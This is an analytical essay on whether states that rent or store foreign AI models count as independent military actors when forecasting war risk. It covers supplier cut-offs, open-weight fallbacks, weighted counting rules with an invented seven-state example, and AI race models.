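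Open-weight models have also been used in security work. In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used them to fight off an attack by OpenAI's models, though it took considerable effort, The Decoder reported. Woodward and Rogoyski list sorting through system logs, prioritizing repairs and reviewing code among the defensive tasks that don't need a frontier model. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid about $15 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6 for the open-weight GLM-5.2.

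A lagging model can even be good enough for attack if the defender is slow. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update.

The case is weaker where success depends on outperforming an opponent. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had closed the gap. A month later, the British and American testers still found Kimi K3 significantly behind on cyber tasks. AISI also warned that the progress it had measured did not show whether open models would repeat the large jumps two closed models made in April. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity," because attackers may have something better.

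The gap may also grow in some fields and shrink in others. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread in repetitive, automated work, while closed developers could dominate an area where they can train on feedback from their many users. An army that relied on open weights would then do well in administration but fall behind in the area closed developers dominated.

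The claim is probably right about most of the hours armed forces would spend using AI. It is much less reliable for cyber operations against a capable opponent, where a small share of the work can have a large effect. The evidence all comes from civilian tests and a few incidents, and RUSI cautions that a benchmark score is not the same as value in a real operation. A defense ministry could learn more by giving its staff a stored model for a month and counting the tasks they could not finish.

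## Whether supplier-dependent states count as independent actors

If suppliers cut off access, a state with its own chips and a stored model could fight for two months with much the same AI it started with, while a state that only rents its models would lose them immediately. A forecaster counting independent actors could exclude both states because neither controls its own supply, or include both because either could start a war.

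### The argument against counting dependent states

The argument for leaving them out has four premises:

1. An independent actor can act against any other state's wishes.
2. A supplier can withdraw something that a dependent state's AI capability needs.
3. The supplier can do so before the capability has served its purpose.
4. The supplier would be willing to do so.

If all four are true, the customer can use the capability only with its supplier's consent, so a forecaster who counts both governments as independent actors counts the supplier's decision twice.

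### Acting against every other state's wishes

No state would count as an independent actor, able to act against every other state's wishes, if that required needing nothing from abroad. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. Mulani lists ASML among the chokepoints that no country escapes, along with TSMC's factories, South Korean memory and China's processing of critical minerals. The United States depends on all of them. Tanner and colleagues find that controlling the whole AI supply chain is infeasible for almost any country. Because no state would pass such a strict test, it doesn't help in estimating the risk of war.

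But these dependencies limit what the United States can acquire, not what it can do with the chips it has. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they already own. The Dutch government would also have reason to hesitate, because ASML's machines need light sources that its subsidiary makes in San Diego.

Losing Taiwan's factories would be much worse. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call reliance on them a critical vulnerability and expect that a Chinese invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI. Even so, the chips already in American data centers would keep running. China's experience also suggests that a producer state can withstand a partial cut-off for years. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and Chinese companies still make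 the strongest open-weight models.

The definition becomes usable if it refers to a particular operation. A state is independent for that operation if no other state can stop it early by withholding something. The state still counts as independent if enemies fight back or allies impose sanctions. The United States and China meet this standard for almost any war they might fight. A dependent state with its own chips and weights also meets it for a short operation, so a definition loose enough to include the producers includes some of their customers.

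### Withdrawing what the capability needs

A supplier can withdraw a rented model, as the US order of June 2026 showed, but it cannot recall weights that a state has stored. Whether a supplier-dependent state counts as an independent actor therefore depends on whether it rents the model or stores the weights itself.

A state that rents access to AI can try to protect itself by using several suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two, preferably from different producer states, with an open-weight model as a fallback. If, for illustration, an American and a Chinese supplier each had a 50 percent chance of cutting off a customer and decided independently, the customer would have a 25 percent chance of losing both. Two American suppliers would offer much less protection against a US government order to cut off access.

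If a defense ministry used a Chinese company as a backup supplier in wartime, any plans it sent the company might reach Beijing. Chatham House also warns that buying from American, Chinese and European providers may make all three suspicious, particularly in defense.

Open weights give a state more independence than supplier-controlled access does, unless the chips that run them need the supplier's continuing consent. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips with the kind of renewable license that CNAS described in 2024. They intend it as a defense against smugglers and "rogue actors," by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. If all exported chips worked this way, very few dependent states could operate their AI independently.

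### Cutting off access in time

A government planning a surprise attack will not tell its supplier, so the supplier may learn of the attack too late to prevent it by cutting off access. The government could spend months using a rented model to find weaknesses in an opponent's networks, save the results on its own computers, and then attack in an afternoon without needing the model again.

A supplier can prevent some of the preparation for an attack without knowing about the attack, by refusing all requests that look like offensive hacking. The US government can also learn of an ally's plans from its own intelligence agencies and order the supplier to cut off access early. But much military preparation looks like ordinary office work. A request to schedule 400 trucks looks the same whether the army is planning an exercise or an invasion.

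In the Suez crisis of 1956, pressure from a powerful ally, the United States, ended a British and French military operation but came too late to prevent a war. Britain and France had hidden from Washington their plan to attack Egypt together with Israel. The United States then refused to support the falling pound, and Britain accepted a ceasefire about a week after it had started bombing.

Whether a supplier's cut-off comes in time depends on whether the forecaster is asking if a state could win a long war or start one. A state needs its AI for years to win a long war but only until the first strike to start one, and a war that lasts a week can still escalate. The argument against counting dependent states as independent actors is therefore much stronger when the question is whether they could win alone than when it is whether they could start a war.

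### Willingness to cut off a customer

Suppliers have reasons not to cut off an ally. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American AI developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes withdrawing access commercially unattractive. An ally that makes something the supplier needs, such as South Korea with its memory chips, can also retaliate. But the June 2026 order overrode an American company's commercial interests, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect more such orders because "instruments, once demonstrated, tend to be reused."

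Suppliers often tolerate wars they could obstruct. Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen in March 2015 with American aircraft and munitions. The United States criticized the civilian deaths, held back some weapons and stopped refueling Saudi aircraft in November 2018, but kept helping to maintain them. It evidently valued the relationship more than it wanted to end the campaign. A forecaster should therefore estimate how likely a supplier is to obstruct a particular operation, and not assume it will do so whenever it disapproves.

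The supplier and customer may also want the same war. Such a war doesn't show whether the customer could have acted alone, but it is still relevant to a forecast because it might not have happened if the customer had not started it. A customer whose supplier would tolerate the operation should therefore be counted among the states that could start a war, but not among those that can defy their suppliers.

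### The argument for counting every state with access

On the opposite view, every state with access to AI counts as an independent actor, whoever owns the servers, because the risk of war depends on who can start one. Almost any government can now get AI that would help it fight, and suppliers seldom stop a customer before the first strike.

Almost any state with an army could start a war without AI, so counting every state that can start one doesn't show how many actors AI has added. AI adds an actor only if it makes a state able or willing to do something it otherwise would not. Using a chatbot to draft press releases about an invasion makes the war AI-assisted only in a trivial sense, but using a model to shut down a neighbor's power grid may give a government a new military option.

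Access is spreading. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that matching a 2023 model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train costs less than ten million in 2026. But they conclude that no state other than the two producers is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. A forecaster therefore has to specify a level of ability before counting independent actors. An older model may be enough to attack a poorly defended power grid, but not to get past the defenses of a state that uses the newest models.

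The record of wars may also make suppliers look weaker than they are, because it leaves out the wars that dependent states decided not to fight. In 1991, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel, and Israeli leaders considered retaliating. The United States refused to share the identification codes that would have kept American and Israeli aircraft from attacking each other. Israel stayed out of the war, partly for this reason and partly because Washington sent Patriot missile batteries and pressed it to hold back. Similar restraint by states that depend on AI suppliers might never become public.

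Even so, a forecaster who ignored dependent states would miss a great deal. Leicht argues in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that countries without frontier developers matter greatly to how advanced AI affects people's lives. The argument is about AI's effects in general, but it applies to war too. A country's place in the supply chain is a poor guide to whether it will fight. Mulani rates Israel as largely dependent and Saudi Arabia as partially sovereign, yet Israel has more experience of using AI in war.

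### Three counting rules

The table compares three ways to count.

| Rule | Number of actors | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers only | Two | Races to build the strongest model | Omits states that could fight a short war with stored models |
| Every state with access | Nearly all states | Estimating how many wars will involve some use of AI | Treats a rented account like a capability the state controls |
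| Weighted count | Depends on the operation | Estimating who could carry out a particular operation | The weights are judgments, not measurements |

In a weighted count, each state's weight is the chance that it could complete a given operation against its supplier's will. The last three premises of the argument against counting dependent states give a way to estimate that chance. Let *a* be the chance that a supplier opposed to the operation tries to cut the state off, *b* the chance that the cut-off comes in time, and *c* the chance that it stops the operation. The state's weight is then *w* = 1 − *abc*.

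Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.9. For a state that only rents, losing the model might be certain to stop the operation, so *c* is 1 and the weight is 0.19. For a state with a tested open-weight model on its own chips, *c* might be 0.25, which gives a weight of about 0.8. The supplier is equally hostile in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the second state's backup model and chips.

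The weighted count is the most useful of the three for estimating the risk of war, because using it requires naming an operation and stating the assumptions about the supplier. But nobody has good data on how often suppliers cut off allies in wartime, so the total is less precise than it looks, and a forecaster should try a range of weights before relying on it.

### An invented example with seven states

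Suppose there are two producers and five dependent states, A to E. The states and the weights below are invented. The two operations are a week-long raid and a two-year war, each fought against the supplier's will.

| State | AI supply | Weight for the raid | Weight for the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Own chips and a domestic model | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | Own chips and a tested open-weight model | 0.8 | 0.4 |
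| C | Rented models, with an untested stored model as a fallback | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| D | A data center at home that a foreign company runs | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| E | Rented models only | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.7 | 1.2 |

If each producer counts as one actor, the total is 4.7 for the raid and 3.2 for the war. Counting only producers gives two in both cases, and counting every state gives seven.

These weights assume that the supplier opposes the operation. If it opposes only half of the raids its customers consider and permits the rest, State E could carry out 60 percent of them instead of 20 percent. The same change for all five dependent states raises the total for the raid from 4.7 to about 5.9. The higher figure is better for forecasting how many raids will happen, while the lower is better for judging who can defy a supplier.

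Some forecasters prefer to count pairs of possible opponents, since a war needs at least two sides. The number of pairs among *n* actors is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Adding five dependent states to the two producers therefore raises the number of actors from two to seven and the number of pairs from one to 21. Ten of the new pairs match a producer with a dependent state, and the other ten match two dependent states.

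Counting pairs of states is a crude way to measure risk because most pairs have no reason to fight. If the two producers have a 1 percent chance of war in a given year and every other pair has a 0.01 percent chance, the 20 additional pairs raise the total yearly risk only from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent. This method also ignores alliances, which can turn one quarrel into a war among many states or deter an attack altogether, and it counts a border skirmish the same as a nuclear exchange.

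Counting pairs also hides the difference between attacker and target. A state needs some independence to start a war against its supplier's will, but it needs none to be attacked. If only the two producers could attack, each would still have six possible targets, making 12 combinations of attacker and target. If all seven states could attack, there would be 42. With the weights for the raid, the figure is about 28 (4.7 × 6). A forecaster who counts only producers as actors should therefore still include wars in which a producer attacks a dependent state.

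### How a supplier's veto could prevent wars

A supplier's power to stop its customer's military operations lowers the risk of war if the supplier is more cautious than the customer. The supplier might refuse to help with an attack, or demand a delay that leaves time for negotiation. If several of its customers are enemies of one another, it could restrain all of them at once.

That benefit depends on the supplier's aims. A supplier that wanted a war could threaten to cut off a reluctant customer's access unless it joined. Supplier control would then make both the coalition and the war larger.

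### How supplier control could make wars more likely or larger

Supplier control can draw the supplier into a customer's war. If an ally's enemy knows that Washington could switch off the model the ally is using to choose targets, it may treat the decision to leave the model running as participation in the war. Something similar has happened with satellites. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told a United Nations committee that commercial satellites used to help Ukraine could be legitimate targets for retaliation.

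The supplier's data centers could become targets too. Strategists already worry about such attacks in races to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a rival might attack American data centers and chip factories to stop such a project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building large data centers far from cities and distinguishing dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. That distinction would be hard to maintain if one data center served both hospitals and an ally's army. An enemy could have reason to attack that data center even if it didn't fear superintelligence, because destroying the servers might be the quickest way to weaken the army.

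A customer that expects a cut-off may also attack sooner, while it still has a frontier model. If it waited for negotiations, it would lose part of its advantage because it would have to fight with a weaker model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar temptation for states to strike a rival before it gains a decisive lead. A supplier that wants to restrain a customer should therefore avoid announcing a cut-off long before it takes effect.

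Attempts to make access more reliable could create new dangers. A 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organization, considers a bargain in which middle powers (advanced economies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea) keep supplying the United States with chips in return for frontier AI. To enforce it, they could demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centers if Washington withdrew access. The author acknowledges that this is for a much later stage, when governments have understood the stakes. The kill switches might deter a deliberate cut-off, but an ally that mistook a technical failure for one could start a conflict with its supplier.

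Dependence on Taiwan also affects the risk of war between the producers themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. If both sides believed AI would decide their future power, the island's chip factories would give them another reason to take risks there.

Supplier control probably prevents some wars that dependent states would otherwise start, but makes the remaining wars more likely to involve a producer. The overall effect could still be worse, because both producers have nuclear weapons and one war that draws them in could do more harm than many that do not.

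### How models of AI races treat the number of actors

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known mathematical treatment of the number of actors, but it is about building AI, not fighting with it. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so teams can improve their chances by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus the winner's safety level.

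Each team also has the same "enmity" *e* toward the others. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*) when *μ* is less than *en*. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 86 percent with seven. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a different model of the race but finds, for a similar reason, that a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe team that wins.

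Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The race model has no suppliers, and each team has its own capability that no other team can take away. A state that rents AI instead of trying to build it would not count as a team. Dependence could make the race safer by reducing the number of teams, if states that would otherwise have built their own AI decided to rent it. But a supplier that often cut off access might increase the number of teams by persuading more states to build their own AI, much as the possibility of losing GPS helped persuade Europe to build Galileo.

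### What forecasts assume about dependent states

Hendrycks and colleagues focus mainly on the great powers. They describe a standoff, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each superpower knows that its rivals would sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI. They propose keeping the most powerful models within a "multipolar regime with responsible states," a middle course between giving them to everyone and letting one state monopolize them. The proposal does not depend on whether those states own their AI or rent it, although a state that rents could lose its place in the regime whenever its supplier chose.

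Dependent states could matter more to this standoff than the focus on superpowers suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect sabotage if *any* rival considers its project unacceptable. Sabotage is much easier than building a frontier model, so a dependent state with good hackers or a well-placed spy might manage it independently, even if it could never build such a model without its supplier.

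Other work divides the world similarly. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is about a race among leading powers, particularly the United States and China. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as humans. A 2025 RAND report explores eight scenarios for AGI's effects on world politics. In "Cold War 2," many developers build AGI, which could strengthen America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s," development is centralized and the United States leads. These scenarios vary how widely AGI development spreads, which is different from varying how much control a supplier has over its customers.

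Studies of middle powers give dependence more weight. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that these states have little chance of competing in a race to superintelligence. They may instead ally with a superpower and hope it wins, a strategy the study calls the "Vassal's Wager." Even if the superpower wins and avoids both catastrophe and a major war, its ally would have no defense against it. A superpower that is falling behind might also attack the leader's AI program, according to the study. Middle powers thus appear mostly as states that suffer the consequences of a war rather than ones that might start it.

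That assumption is reasonable if superintelligence soon gives one state overwhelming power, but less convincing for the years before then, or if progress slows. According to the same study, weaker AI could still create disruptive military capabilities, and the future becomes harder to predict if AI stops improving before it can automate its own development. Under those conditions, an older model running on a middle power's own chips might be enough for a regional war.

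Negele, Juijn and colleagues warn in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025) that Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalization. They put European developers 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, estimate that Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and find that its main sources of leverage give it limited influence. These findings describe Europe's bargaining position, but they do not show whether a country such as France could finish a particular operation after a supplier cut off its access.

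Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers: specializing in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other states, and hedging among several suppliers. It calls alignment "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able" to provide access. Forethought's essay advises middle powers to bargain for access, with China as an alternative supplier, and does not recommend that they try to build their own frontier models. It also lists a greater likelihood of war as one disadvantage of a world with many strong powers. Both works treat a supplier's decision as important, but neither estimates how likely that decision is to stop a war.

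No published forecast appears to both count independent military AI actors and treat supplier control as a separate variable. A forecaster who uses a number from this literature should therefore check whether it refers to states that can build frontier AI, states that can use it, or states that could keep using it against a supplier's will.
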